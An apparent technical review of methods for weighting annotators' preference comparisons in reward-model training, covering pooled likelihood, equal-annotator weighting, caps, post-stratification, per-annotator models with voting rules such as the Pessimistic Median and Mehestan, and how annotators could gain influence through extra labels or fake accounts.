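Equal-annotator weighting is less precise than the other simple method only when people are very similar. With these counts, it becomes more precise once the standard deviation of people's rates exceeds 0.03. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.32.

Medical statisticians have found a similar pattern. *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design* reports that the precision lost to unequal group sizes depends on how the analysis weights the groups, and that the loss is rarely more than 10% with one common type of model. If the ten annotators had made 100 comparisons each, the variance would have been only about 2% lower than with the real counts and the best weights. With the real counts and pooled weights, it is more than three times as high.

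The same weights have to serve for every question, but pooling is more accurate where people mostly agree and equal weighting is more accurate where they differ widely. In this example, equal weighting raises the error from 0.009 to 0.017 where people agree and lowers it from 0.183 to 0.103 where they differ, a much larger change. A real dataset may have only a handful of comparisons on some topics, and the precision lost to equal weighting would matter more there. A developer who doesn't know how much people differ can reasonably compromise with a cap or a value of α between 0 and 1.

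The calculation changes if the developer cares only about these ten people, not a wider population. Differences between people then cause no sampling error, and Kish's formula correctly describes the noise. Equal-annotator weighting has a standard error of 0.017, but pooling is off by 0.48 because the busy annotators here are the ones who prefer A.

### What happens when the weights change in real data

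Biostatisticians call cluster size informative when the size of a group is related to its members' outcomes. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) gives an example from toxicology. Pregnant animals that are especially sensitive to a toxin may have smaller litters and more pups with birth defects. Counting every pup equally then understates the risk in a typical mother's litter. An annotator corresponds to a litter and a comparison to a pup, and the error is the covariance between counts and preferences described earlier. Weighting each pup by one over its litter size gives the average for a typical litter. Seaman and colleagues warn that allowing for informative sizes reduces precision when sizes are uninformative.

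Both averages are legitimate, but they answer different questions. *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus guide for trials that randomize whole groups, treats the choice between them as part of defining what a trial is meant to find out. *Saturation in G* (2026) treats both as members of one family of averages, in which each group has a weight λ. Setting λ to the group's size counts individuals equally, and setting λ = 1 counts groups equally. Trials often count individuals equally because the individuals are the patients. In preference data, each group is one person's comparisons, so the same concern for people favors λ = 1.

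Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, compared weighting patients equally with weighting hospitals equally in a completed trial. Each of the six hospitals, which had between 91 and 201 patients, had used one of two rules for giving blood transfusions to patients with internal bleeding. The two weightings gave estimates that differed by more than 10% on 5 of 17 outcomes. On a score of how healthy patients felt, the estimated benefit of the stricter rule was 4.15 points when patients had equal weight and 2.84 when hospitals did. Both estimates were very uncertain, and their confidence intervals overlapped almost completely, so the difference doesn't prove that hospital size was related to the results. But the largest hospital had only about twice as many patients as the smallest, and the number of comparisons per annotator in preference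 data is often far more unequal.

Kahan and colleagues also tried a standard model with weights chosen for precision. It gave 3.23, which estimates neither average. The precision-based weights in the previous calculation have the same weakness. If people's rates had a standard deviation of only 0.05, those weights would count a busy annotator about 2.2 times as much as an occasional one. Any relation between the number of comparisons people make and their preferences would then bias the result, although less than pooling would.

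A developer can test for such a relation. *Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) describes a test that reshuffles the treatments among groups thousands of times and checks how often chance gives a result as extreme as the real one. With preference data, a developer could reshuffle the comparison counts among the annotators instead. In the example, 45 different pairs of annotators could have been the busy ones, and only the actual pair puts the pooled rate so far from the equal-annotator rate, so chance would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time.

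The same choice arises in federated learning, which trains one model on data held by many separate clients, such as phones or companies. The standard method weights client k by its share of the data, n_k / Σ_j n_j. *Federated Learning with Fair Averaging* (2021) notes that the model can then be much more accurate for some clients than for others. According to *Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019), training on the combined data fits the model to a mix in which each client counts in proportion to the data it supplied, and the model may serve a different mix.

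In *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026), giving clients equal weight on a dataset of pet images raised accuracy by 1.37 percentage points over weighting them by size, with a gain in all ten runs. UPGrad, a more elaborate method that tries to avoid updates that harm any client, gained only 0.52 points. Equal weighting was a modest change, raising the smaller half of the clients from 43.4% of the weight to 50%. On CIFAR-10, another image dataset, UPGrad's gain grew as client sizes became more unequal and vanished when they were equal. This pattern fits the explanation that the gain came from shifting weight toward small clients, but those runs didn't test this separately. Image labels have correct answers, so these results can't show how equal weighting works when people disagree about values.

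Ghafouri and colleagues provide a small comparison for preference data. In PRISM they found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same model's response to the same prompt twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on different occasions. The team sorted the cases into four types, such as a lack of any real opinion or a misunderstanding of the task. The average score gap within each type, mentioned earlier, changed by less than one point when annotators counted equally instead of cases. Over all 44 cases it changed more, from 34.96 points with cases counted equally to 33.17 with annotators counted equally, which means that people with more of these cases tended to have larger gaps.

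This comparison provides little evidence about reward models because it measures how inconsistent people are rather than which responses they prefer, and it leaves out everyone whose repeated ratings were close together. Neither it nor the hospital and image studies involved training a reward model with each weighting.

### Rare comparisons, single prompts and missing identities

Equal-annotator weighting gives the most weight per comparison to the annotators who made the fewest comparisons. If an eleventh annotator joins and makes only one comparison, that comparison counts as much as all 400 from a busy annotator. It has one eleventh of the total weight, even if it was a misclick. By Kish's formula, adding this annotator cuts the effective number of comparisons from 308 to 91.

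A cap prevents this because people below it still get weight in proportion to their number of comparisons. With a cap of 25, the newcomer has 1/251 of the total weight and the effective number stays at about 309. That share may be too small for someone whose view is as relevant as anyone's. Weighting for the most precise estimate would give the newcomer a little over half the weight of a person with 25 comparisons, since even one choice is useful evidence when people differ a lot.

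Annotators with equal total weight also have unequal influence on a single prompt, as the comparison with cumulative voting showed. If a busy annotator and an occasional one each judge a prompt once and disagree, the occasional one has 94% of the weight on it. The rest of the busy annotator's weight is spread over 399 other comparisons, which may be about subjects that users care about less.

The weights may also have little effect on a large reward model. They determine how the model resolves conflicts between comparisons. If nearly every prompt has only one judgment, a flexible model trained for long enough could predict almost all the judgments correctly, whatever the weights. Stopping training early, or limiting how closely the model fits individual comparisons, would make the weights matter more.

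All of these corrections require a record of who made each comparison, though a pseudonym is enough. Developers who combine several datasets also need to know whether the same person appears in more than one, because otherwise that person will receive a full share of weight from each.

### Weighting toward a target population

Equal weight for every annotator makes the reward model represent the annotator pool, which may look quite unlike the people who will use the model. If the developer knows the makeup of those users, a further adjustment, which survey statisticians call post-stratification, can correct for some of the difference. Let W_g be group g's share of the target population and m_g the number of annotators from that group. Each comparison by annotator i in group g then gets the weight

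W_g / (m_g · n_i).

Dividing by n_i gives each person within a group the same total weight, dividing by m_g sets the group's total weight to 1, and multiplying by W_g scales that total to the group's share of the population.

In the earlier example of 100 annotators, the half over 55 prefer response A 80% of the time and the younger half 30%. Pooling gave A a rate of 0.40 and equal-annotator weighting 0.55. If 30% of the intended users are over 55, the post-stratified rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. Equal-annotator weighting would therefore pick A, although the target population prefers B overall. Pooling correctly picks B, but only because the younger annotators' extra comparisons happened to offset their underrepresentation among the annotators.

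Kish's formula, applied here to people, shows that the weights reduce the effective number of annotators from 100 to about 86. The reduction grows quickly when a group is scarce. If only one annotator were over 55, that person would hold 30% of the total weight, and if none were, no weighting could make up for their absence. Post-stratification also assumes that the annotators in a group resemble the rest of that group. Older people who sign up for online work may have different tastes from older people who don't.

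*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses a target dataset, rather than a list of population shares, to weight the training data of Bradley–Terry reward models. It weights individual comparisons, not annotators. If a few people supplied most of the target dataset, their preferences would most influence which training data counts as useful.

### Inferring group shares from pooled comparisons

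Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to represent groups fairly without knowing who belongs to them. They call their goal population-proportional alignment, meaning that if 30% of people like a response best, the model should give it about 30% of the time, or at least not much less.

Their method starts from the pooled win rates. Let P(a beats b) be the fraction of people who prefer a to b, and define

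u_a = the lowest of response a's win rates against the other responses.

People whose favorite response is a choose it in every comparison, so a's win rate, u_a, is at least their share of the population. The model then gives each response a with probability u_a divided by the sum of all the u's.

Suppose 50% of people rank three responses a, b, c from best to worst, 30% rank them b, c, a, and 20% rank them c, b, a. Response a wins half of its comparisons with each rival, so u_a = 0.5. Response b wins half against a and 80% against c, so u_b = 0.5. Response c wins half against a but only 20% against b, so u_c = 0.2. These values sum to 1.2, and the model gives the responses 42%, 42% and 17% of the time. The true shares of favorites are 50%, 30% and 20%. Each response gets at least 1/1.2, or 83%, of its true share, and Kim's team proves that this guarantee holds in general. An exact match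 is impossible in general because populations with different shares of favorites can produce the same win rates.

In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, the new method chose every movie at least 49% as often as its share of favorites required, while RLHF never chose some people's favorites. But the new method's choices beat a randomly chosen movie only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF.

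Whether the win rates are shares of people depends on how the developer estimates them. Kim and colleagues define a dataset as a list of prompts, preferred responses and rejected responses, without recording which annotator made each comparison. They estimate P(a beats b) as the fraction of comparisons between a and b that a won. In their movie test, they drew each of 100,000 comparisons independently from the population's preferences. A group could supply more than its share only by chance, so shares of comparisons matched shares of people on average.

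In the ten-annotator pool, the share of comparisons that A wins differs from the share of annotators who prefer A. Suppose everyone chooses without error, with the two busy annotators always picking A and the other eight always picking B. A wins 800 of the 1,000 comparisons, so u_A = 0.8 and u_B = 0.2. The method's upper limit on the share of people whose favorite is B is therefore 20%, but the true share is 80%. The model would give A 80% of the time, in proportion to comparisons. Weighting each comparison by 1/n_i when estimating the win rates swaps the two values and makes the limits correct again, but it requires annotator identities, which the method was designed to do without.

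## Fitting each annotator separately and then combining the results

Equal-annotator weighting still fits one model to everyone's comparisons. A developer who knows who made each comparison can instead fit a separate preference model to each annotator, then combine the models so that each has one vote. The number of comparisons a person made then affects how precisely the developer knows that person's preferences, but it should no longer affect how much those preferences count.

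Separate models can also predict how annotators would have judged prompts they never saw. If every model's predictions are counted equally on every prompt, annotators have equal weight both on each prompt and in total, which reweighting cannot achieve when annotators made different numbers of comparisons. This works only if the predictions are right.

### Moral dilemmas and food donations

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, applied the idea to self-driving cars. They used data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors see a car about to cause a deadly accident and choose which of two outcomes they prefer. They fit a model to each person's comparisons, merged these models into a single summary, and used it to settle each new dilemma by a vote. Each model is a list of weights on features such as the number and age of the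 victims.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under their model of choice, plurality, Borda, Copeland and many other voting rules all accept the option with the highest score in the summary model. The outcome therefore depends on how the individual models are merged, whichever of these rules is used for the final vote.

They suggest asking each person for a few dozen comparisons. The Moral Machine data has 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, an average of 14 each, which is very few for estimating someone's moral views. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a separate model with 20 weights to each of 200 Moral Machine participants, who had made 69 comparisons on average. The models correctly predicted only 60% of the choices held back from fitting, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

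A system for 412 Food Rescue, a charity that passes on donated food, used a separate model for each person. People involved with the charity compared possible recipients of a donation, and the system then chose who should get each new donation by taking a vote across their models. Wojtowicz's team reuses a version of this data with 45 comparisons from each of 19 people, so unequal counts were not a problem there.

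*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) also applies voting rules to the outputs of separate models, using Moral Machine data, but it fits one model per country. If the fit pools a country's answers in the usual way, the people who answered most still have the most influence on their country's model.

### Averaging the models

Noothigattu's team merged the models by averaging their weights. For a single choice between A and B, annotator i's model is a score gap θ_i, and the best estimate of it is log(p_i / (1 − p_i)), where p_i is the fraction of comparisons in which they picked A. In the ten-annotator pool used throughout, the two busy annotators have gaps of about +2.2 and the other eight have gaps of about −2.2. The average is −1.3, so B wins, as it should if people count equally.

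Now suppose an eleventh annotator makes three comparisons and picks A every time. The likelihood σ(θ)³ keeps rising as θ grows, so the best estimate is infinite, and the software has to stop at some finite value. If it stops at 15, the eleven gaps add up to 15 − 6 × 2.2 = +1.8, so A wins, and the eleventh annotator's three answers outweigh those of eight people who gave 25 each.

Annotators with the fewest comparisons are the most likely to get these extreme estimates. Someone who prefers A 90% of the time has a 73% chance of picking it every time in 3 comparisons, 7% in 25, and practically none in 400. Averaging therefore gives some annotators too much influence because they supplied so little data, which is the reverse of the original problem.

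Even with plenty of data, a large θ_i means that a person chooses consistently, which isn't the same as having strong preferences. A careful annotator with mild preferences can have larger weights than a hurried annotator with strong ones.

A developer could limit the damage from extreme estimates by rescaling every annotator's vector of weights to the same length before averaging. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study this method with two groups, each unanimous. They find that the minority wins less than its proportional share of the cases on which the groups disagree, and that the shortfall grows as the groups' preferences diverge. By their formulas, a minority of 20% wins about 16% of these cases if the two groups' vectors are at right angles, 6% if they are 150 degrees apart, and none if they are exactly opposed.

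### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Averages are also easy to manipulate. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two annotators and two features, which we can call clarity and warmth. The first annotator values only clarity and the second only warmth, so their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Response a has half a unit of each feature, and response b has three quarters of a unit of clarity and no warmth. The weights add up to (1, 1), so response a scores 1 and response b scores 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth by answering as if their weights were (1, −1), the total becomes (1, 0) and response b, which that annotator prefers, wins.

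A median is harder for one annotator to move than a sum. Suppose a third annotator agrees with the second. If the developer adds up the weights, the first annotator can still make b win by exaggerating more, but if the developer takes the median weight on each feature, the median for warmth is 1 whatever the first annotator says. The same is true of extreme estimates, since in the pool of eleven the median gap is −2.2 even if the newcomer's is infinite.

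The method that Kleine Buening's team proposes, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, builds on this. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the kind of fit described at the beginning.) Let there be m annotators with n comparisons each, and q features. The method then has five steps:

1. Fit a list of q weights to each annotator's own comparisons.
2. Around each fit, mark out a region of other weights that the data cannot rule out. The region shrinks roughly as √(q/n), and it is widest in directions that the annotator's questions hardly tested.
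3. Pick one point from each annotator's region and take the median of each weight separately. Do this for every possible choice of points, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each candidate model by the worst result it would get under any median in the set.
5. Choose the model whose worst result is best.

The pessimism in steps 4 and 5 keeps the method from betting on behavior that the data says little about.

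The authors prove two main guarantees. Leaving out constants and logarithms, no annotator can gain more than about κ_i √(q/n) by misreporting. The factor κ_i is large if annotator i's questions cover the range of possible behavior badly. It depends on the questions and not the answers, so annotators cannot change it by answering differently. The second guarantee is that, if annotators are truthful, the chosen model's average benefit falls short of the best possible by at most about

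√(q/m) + m · κ · √(q/n),

where κ measures how badly the worst-covered annotator's questions test the best model's behavior. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and the second from errors in the individual fits.

The second term grows with the number of annotators. To keep it constant while recruiting ten times as many people, a developer would need a hundred times as many comparisons from each, or a thousand times as many in total. The result is only an upper bound, and actual performance may be much better. But the factor m remains in the bound even when all annotators have the same preferences, in which case an ordinary pooled fit would benefit from the extra data.

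The guarantees also need strong assumptions. Scores must be linear in known features, and the developer must be able to set each feature independently of the others. Formally, the feature averages that different models can produce must fill a box. Features of text are rarely independent, since a very detailed answer cannot also be very short. Without some such assumption, the paper proves, any method that completely removes the incentive to misreport can be limited to 1/m of the best average benefit, where m is the number of annotators.

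Taking the median of each weight separately can even reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose three annotators judge responses by whether they include examples, caveats and jokes. Each strongly likes a different one of these features and mildly dislikes the other two, with weights (3, −1, −1), (−1, 3, −1) and (−1, −1, 3). All three annotators prefer a response with all the features to one with none, since 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. But the median of every weight is −1, so the combined model gives the response with all the features a score of −3 and ranks it below the one with none. The result is the same for any number of annotators split equally among these three views. The first term of the bound can therefore shrink as annotators join only if the median weights in the population match the average ones.

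### One vote each, by lottery

A median also gives minorities very little influence. In the two-group model that Feffer and colleagues study, taking the median of each weight lets the majority win every dispute. A random dictatorship, which follows one person chosen at random with equal chances, gives the minority influence in exact proportion to its size, and nobody gains by lying. Feffer and colleagues also report the standard objection that this method leaves too much to chance, particularly for important decisions.

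A chatbot already chooses its words partly at random, so choosing its answers by lottery is less strange than choosing laws that way. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to build such an equal-chance lottery into a single model. The developer fits each annotator separately and uses the fits to predict which response each person would choose on every query the model is likely to face. These predictions give the fraction of annotators predicted to favor the first response to each query. The developer then finds the single list of weights whose effects on people's welfare match those of the lottery. In their linear setting, the developer can find these weights with one more Bradley–Terry fit, using the predicted vote fractions in place of the recorded comparisons.

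So the second fit works like the pooled fit, but on a dataset in which everyone has answered every question once. In the ten-annotator pool, the compiled model gives A 20% of the time, because two of the annotators prefer it. If annotators agree completely on some queries, an exact match may require infinitely large weights, but a developer can get as close as they like with finite ones.

Wojtowicz's team tested the method on the Community Alignment dataset. They kept the 2,387 annotators who had at least 20 responses, turned each chatbot response into 15 numerical features, and fitted a list of weights to each person, using about 57 comparisons on average. They then calculated how well each person would do under several models, again measured against coin flips, but did not train a chatbot on the results.

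Welfare varied widely between people under the compiled lottery, and some did worse than under coin flips. The same was true of ordinary RLHF and of the model with the highest average welfare. Equal chances of being drawn therefore don't guarantee that everyone benefits. But when choices were nearly free of error, welfare varied less under the lottery than under the other two, on this dataset and on three others.

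Average welfare was 26% below the highest achievable. On the other datasets the shortfall was 16% for kidney allocation, 31% for the food donations and 42% for the Moral Machine. It was larger where people were more evenly divided. The paper also tries a model that maximizes average welfare while keeping every person above a chosen minimum. This protected the people who would otherwise have done worst, but it lowered the average, and by more as the minimum rose.

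In theory, the loss has no limit. Suppose one person in ten values A over B by 19 units, while the other nine value B over A by 1. A is then worth an average of 1 unit more per person than B, so always giving A beats a coin flip by 0.5 units per person. The lottery gives A only a tenth of the time, so it does 0.4 units per person worse than a coin flip. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that for any random dictatorship, whatever each person's chance of being picked, some set of preferences reduces its welfare to an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible. They found no such pattern in their four datasets. However, they estimated strength of preference from the consistency of people's choices, so the test could miss a minority that cares intensely but chooses no more consistently than anyone else.

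### Mehestan and limits on one person's effect

Some systems collect scores instead of comparisons, and people use scales differently. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) introduces Mehestan, a method for combining such scores when each voter scores only a few of the items and some voters may be malicious.

Their example has four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half of the voters score the first three items and half score the last three. An obvious way to make the scores comparable is to rescale each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1. The first group's scores become 0, 1/3 and 1, and the second group's become 0, 2/3 and 1. The groups now disagree about the two items they both scored, although they have the same preferences. Averaging the rescaled scores for each item gives 0, 0.17, 0.83 and 1, but the correct spacing is 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1.

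Mehestan starts with the same stretching and then uses the shared items to align the voters' scores. For each pair of voters, it takes the ratio of the gaps between items that both scored, which shows how much one voter's scale must be stretched to match the other's. It combines these ratios into one stretching factor per voter, and then finds a shift for each voter in the same way. In the example, the gap between the two shared items is 2/3 for both groups, so no more stretching is needed, and shifting the second group up by 1/3 relative to the first makes them agree perfectly.

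The last step combines the adjusted scores x_i for each item with a regularized median:

QrMed_L = the z that minimizes z²/(2L) + Σ_i |z − x_i|.

The sum alone would give an ordinary median. The first term pulls the result toward zero, and a larger L weakens the pull. Setting the slope to zero gives z = L × (number of scores above z − number below z), unless z lands exactly on someone's score. If only one person has scored an item, the result is at most L, even if that person enters a million, whereas an ordinary median or average would return the million.

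Allouah and colleagues prove two main properties of Mehestan. The first, Lipschitz resilience, means that removing any one voter changes each item's final score by at most L, so F malicious voters can change a score by at most F · L. Mehestan meets this limit overall by running each step with a stricter limit of L/7. The second, sparse unanimity, means that if all voters have the same underlying preferences and enough of them take part, Mehestan recovers those preferences despite missing scores and different scales.

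"Enough" can be a lot. Every two voters must have at least two items in common to which both gave different scores, and every item needs more than

N_0 = (8/L) · (largest gap between true scores / smallest nonzero gap)²

voters. For the four items above, the ratio of gaps is 4, so with L = 0.1 the formula asks for more than 1,280 voters per item. This number is sufficient but not always necessary. In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, Mehestan recovered the true scores well once people had scored enough items in common. When they had scored very few, simply stretching everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1 and taking medians worked better. Setting L to 0.1 cost little accuracy when all voters were honest and helped considerably when some were malicious.

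Preference data for chatbots would often fail the first condition. In PRISM, no two participants rated the same conversation, so they have no shared items that could be used to align their scales. A developer could have each annotator's fitted model score a common set of responses, but the method would then depend on how accurate those models are.

Unanimity is also a weak requirement for a voting system. A natural stronger requirement is that the system recover any preferences shared by a majority of sufficiently active voters. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no method with Lipschitz resilience can do this. If they are right, a developer who limits every person's effect in this way cannot also guarantee that the results reflect majority preferences when most people have scored only a few items.

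Mehestan limits a person's effect on each item, but not their total effect. Someone who scores 300 items can directly move 300 results by up to L each, while someone who scores ten can move only ten. In this respect, Mehestan resembles approval voting more than equal-annotator weighting.

### How comparison counts come back

All these methods need a good estimate of each person's preferences, and the estimates are worse for people who made few comparisons. Developers have several ways to deal with this, most of which give some influence back to the annotators who made many comparisons.

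The simplest way to handle annotators with few comparisons is to exclude them. The Community Alignment experiment required at least 20 responses per annotator, which removed about a third of the dataset's 3,603 annotators and left them with no chance of being drawn in the "equal" lottery.

Noise weakens the votes of the people who remain. Suppose a person prefers A 60% of the time. With 400 comparisons, the developer will almost certainly identify A as their favorite. With 25 comparisons, there is a 15% chance that B wins more of them and gets the person's vote. The average net vote for A, counting votes for A minus votes for B, is then about 0.7 per person. With five comparisons, it falls to about 0.4.

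The standard statistical remedy is shrinkage, which moves uncertain estimates toward the group average. Let x_i be the rate at which annotator i picked A and g the group average. The shrunken estimate is

b_i · x_i + (1 − b_i) · g, where b_i = τ² / (τ² + s²/n_i).

As before, τ² is the variance between people and s² is the variance of a single choice. An annotator with many comparisons has b_i near 1 and keeps their own estimate, while one with few comparisons gets mostly the group's estimate. This makes predictions about individuals more accurate on average, but it also replaces part of each occasional annotator's vote with the group's view, which busy annotators may have influenced most.

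Take the usual ten people and counts, but with milder preferences. The two busy annotators pick A in 60% of their 400 comparisons, and the other eight pick it in 40% of their 25. The average over people is 0.44, so B should win. The pooled rate is 0.56. Here τ² is 0.0064 and s² is 0.24, which makes b_i about 0.91 for the busy annotators and 0.40 for the others. If g is the pooled rate, the estimate for each occasional annotator becomes

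0.40 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.56 = 0.496,

and the estimate for each busy one is 0.597. The average of the ten estimates is now 0.516, so A wins, even though the developer fitted everyone separately and gave each person one vote.

The size of the effect depends on how the developer calculates g:

| Group average used for shrinkage | Weight of the two busy annotators | Combined rate for A |
|---|---|---|
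| No shrinkage | 20% | 0.44 |
| Every annotator counts equally | 28% | 0.46 |
| Weighted for precision | 36% | 0.47 |
| Every comparison counts equally | 58% | 0.52 |

Even an equally weighted group average gives extra influence to annotators with many comparisons, because their data mostly determine their own votes and, through the average, also affect everyone else's. In the third case, fitting each annotator separately and then combining the results gives exactly the same answer as the most precise weighting in the previous section.

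Shrinkage matters less when people differ a lot. With the original preferences of 90% and 10%, shrinking toward the pooled rate raises the busy annotators' weight only from 20% to 22%. But real models have many parameters to estimate. In the Community Alignment experiment, there are 57 comparisons for 15 features, or fewer than four per feature.

A developer who only needs the average rate can skip shrinkage, since errors in the individual rates tend to cancel out. This doesn't work for the models' weights, because the estimate for a perfectly consistent annotator is infinite. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid infinite estimates with a penalty that pulls every weight toward zero instead of toward the group. That keeps other people's views out of each fit, but the pull is stronger on people with less data. For example, if θ is the score gap between A and B and the penalty is θ²/2, an annotator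 who picks A 90% of the time gets a gap of 2.14 after 400 comparisons and 1.62 after 25. In an average of the models, the annotator with 400 comparisons therefore counts about 1.3 times as much. The lottery uses only which response each person prefers, so its result doesn't change if the penalty shrinks all of someone's weights by the same proportion. Usually the penalty shrinks the poorly tested weights more, which can change some of the predicted votes.

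Annotators with more comparisons can also regain extra influence through shared features. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, note that one person's comparisons may be too few to fit an accurate model. One of their solutions is to learn a small set of features from everyone's comparisons, then fit only a few weights for each person. They analyze the case where everyone makes the same number of comparisons. With unequal counts, the features would mostly describe what the busy annotators care about. If those two people care about length, the other eight care about tone, and the model can learn only one feature, it will probably learn length. The eight would then have weights close to zero, and no voting rule applied afterwards could recover their views on tone.

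A developer can check whether annotators still influence the result unequally by removing one annotator's comparisons, running both stages again and measuring how much the result changes. Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly calculate how much each person's participation helps or harms every other person. To check the calculation's reliability, they split each annotator's comparisons into two random halves and repeated it on each. For kidney allocation, with 480 comparisons per person, the two sets of results correlated at 0.90. For Community Alignment the correlation was 0.39, which is too low to say with much confidence how any one annotator affects another.

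## Gaining influence by labeling more or opening more accounts

The calculations so far treat the number of accounts and the number of comparisons in each as fixed, but people can change both. Someone who cares about the result can label more comparisons or open a second account. Labeling more increases their influence under the pooled likelihood, while a second account does so under equal-annotator weighting. Any rule that bases an account's weight on its number of comparisons lets people gain influence in at least one of these ways, unless it gives every account zero weight.

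### Two ways to change the winner

In the ten-annotator pool, A wins 740 of the 1,000 comparisons although eight of the ten people prefer B. Under the pooled likelihood, one of those eight can reverse the result alone by labeling more. If that person keeps choosing B 90% of the time, 600 more comparisons produce a tie, and more than 600 make B win. Splitting the extra comparisons across several accounts would not change the result, because each comparison adds one term to the likelihood whichever account it comes from.

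Under equal-annotator weighting, B wins, and labeling more doesn't change anyone's weight. But one of the two busy annotators can divide their existing 400 comparisons among eight accounts with 50 each. Nine accounts then prefer A and eight prefer B, so A wins with a rate of 0.52. A second account doubles a person's weight, and each further account adds the same amount. Methods that fit each annotator separately have the same weakness, since they give every account a vote or an entry in a lottery.

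Annotators can gain influence without seeking it. Those paid per task have a reason to label more, and if each account has a limit on paid work, they also have a reason to open another account.

### Why no weighting prevents both

Let f(n) ≥ 0 be the total weight of an account with n comparisons. The pooled likelihood has f(n) = n, and equal-annotator weighting has f(n) = 1. If splitting an account never pays, then

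f(a) + f(b) ≤ f(a + b) for all a and b.

If splitting n comparisons across n accounts, with one each, never increases influence, then n · f(1) ≤ f(n). If labeling more never increases influence either, then f(n) ≤ f(1). Together these give n · f(1) ≤ f(1), which for n = 2 requires f(1) = 0. Then f(n) is also zero for every n, so nobody's comparisons count.

Even if each account's weight depends on everyone's counts, people can still gain influence by labeling more or opening more accounts, as long as the shares of the total weight add up to 1 and accounts with equal counts get equal shares. Suppose two people make one comparison each, so each has half the weight. If the first person makes another comparison, their share must not rise above one half, or they would gain influence by labeling more. But if they put the two comparisons in separate accounts, they would hold two of three accounts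 with equal counts, and therefore two thirds of the weight.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, study the same splitting condition for Bitcoin, where miners contribute computing power and compete for a reward. They prove that if miners care only about their average reward, dividing the reward in proportion to computing power is the only rule that ignores names, pays out the whole reward, and makes neither splitting nor merging accounts profitable. The same rule applied to comparisons instead of computing power is the pooled likelihood. If merging is allowed to be profitable, other rules also make splitting unprofitable, such as weights proportional to the square of the count. Squaring would give a person with 400 comparisons 256 times the weight of a person with 25, so it prevents splitting by making the original inequality much worse.

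### Where caps and partial weights fall

The table shows the share of the total weight that one of the two busy annotators can get in the ten-annotator pool if the other nine change nothing. The square-root rule is the partial weighting with α = ½ described earlier.

| Rule | 400 comparisons, 1 account | 800 comparisons, 1 account | 400 comparisons, 16 accounts | 400 comparisons, 400 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
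| Pooled | 40% | 57% | 40% | 40% |
| Square root of count | 25% | 32% | 57% | 87% |
| Cap of 25 | 10% | 10% | 64% | 64% |
| Equal-annotator | 10% | 10% | 64% | 98% |

The square-root rule rewards both labeling more and opening more accounts. With a cap of c comparisons, f(n) equals n up to c and stays at c after that. An annotator below the cap therefore gains only by labeling more, and one above it gains only by splitting their comparisons across accounts.

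A cap makes it take more work to gain influence through fake accounts. Under equal-annotator weighting, an account with one comparison has a full vote, but under a cap of 25 it needs 25 comparisons. Someone with many accounts can never have more total weight than the number of comparisons they made. Their share can still be higher than under pooling (64% against 40% in the table), because the cap still limits the weight of the other busy annotator, who has only one account. With a higher cap, each fake account needs more comparisons to get a full vote, but honest annotators' weights can differ more.

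### False-name-proof voting

Researchers who study online voting call a rule false-name-proof if no voter ever benefits from casting additional votes. Their theorems cover every way of turning votes into a decision, not only weighted sums. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) also requires that no voter benefit from abstaining (called participation) and that the rule treat all options alike. He proves that such a rule can follow the votes only when they are unanimous about a randomly drawn pair of options, and must otherwise leave the choice to chance. With two options, the rule flips a coin even if the vote is 100 to 1, as Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*.

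Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, give a short argument about voting rules that don't use chance. They consider only the simplest manipulation, casting the same vote again. False-name-proofness means that the repeated vote cannot help the person casting it. The same vote could also come from a new voter with the same preferences, and participation means that voting cannot hurt that person. So if people with those preferences are never indifferent between two options, the extra vote cannot change the outcome. The rule can therefore depend on which preferences appear among the votes, but not on how many people hold them. When some votes favor A and others B, the rule must pick the same option whatever the numbers, so it cannot treat A and B alike.

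This is replication invariance applied to whole accounts. Ignoring copies of one person's comparisons is reasonable when the developer knows who made them. Otherwise, the copies may come from different people who agree, and ignoring them would mean ignoring how many people agree.

The theorems don't cover labeling more comparisons, because each vote in them already contains the voter's full preference. Their standard is also strict: extra votes must never help the person casting them, however everyone else votes. Majority rule fails this standard even if extra votes would help only in close contests.

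Some rules resist fake accounts by favoring one option. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe earlier work on rules under which an item is chosen if anyone votes for it, or only if everyone does. For example, a chatbot could include a warning whenever at least one annotator wants it. Opening extra accounts would then give an annotator no more influence, but a majority would also have no more influence than a single annotator. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes a rule that keeps the status quo unless a large enough majority votes for change. This rule can work with up to a third of the votes fake. If a fraction s of votes is fake, a threshold of (1 + s)/2 ensures that change needs the support of at least half the real voters. Real voters make up 1 − s of the total, so they can reach that threshold on their own only if s is at most one third. A developer could treat the current model's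 behavior as the status quo, but would need a reliable upper limit on the share of fake votes.

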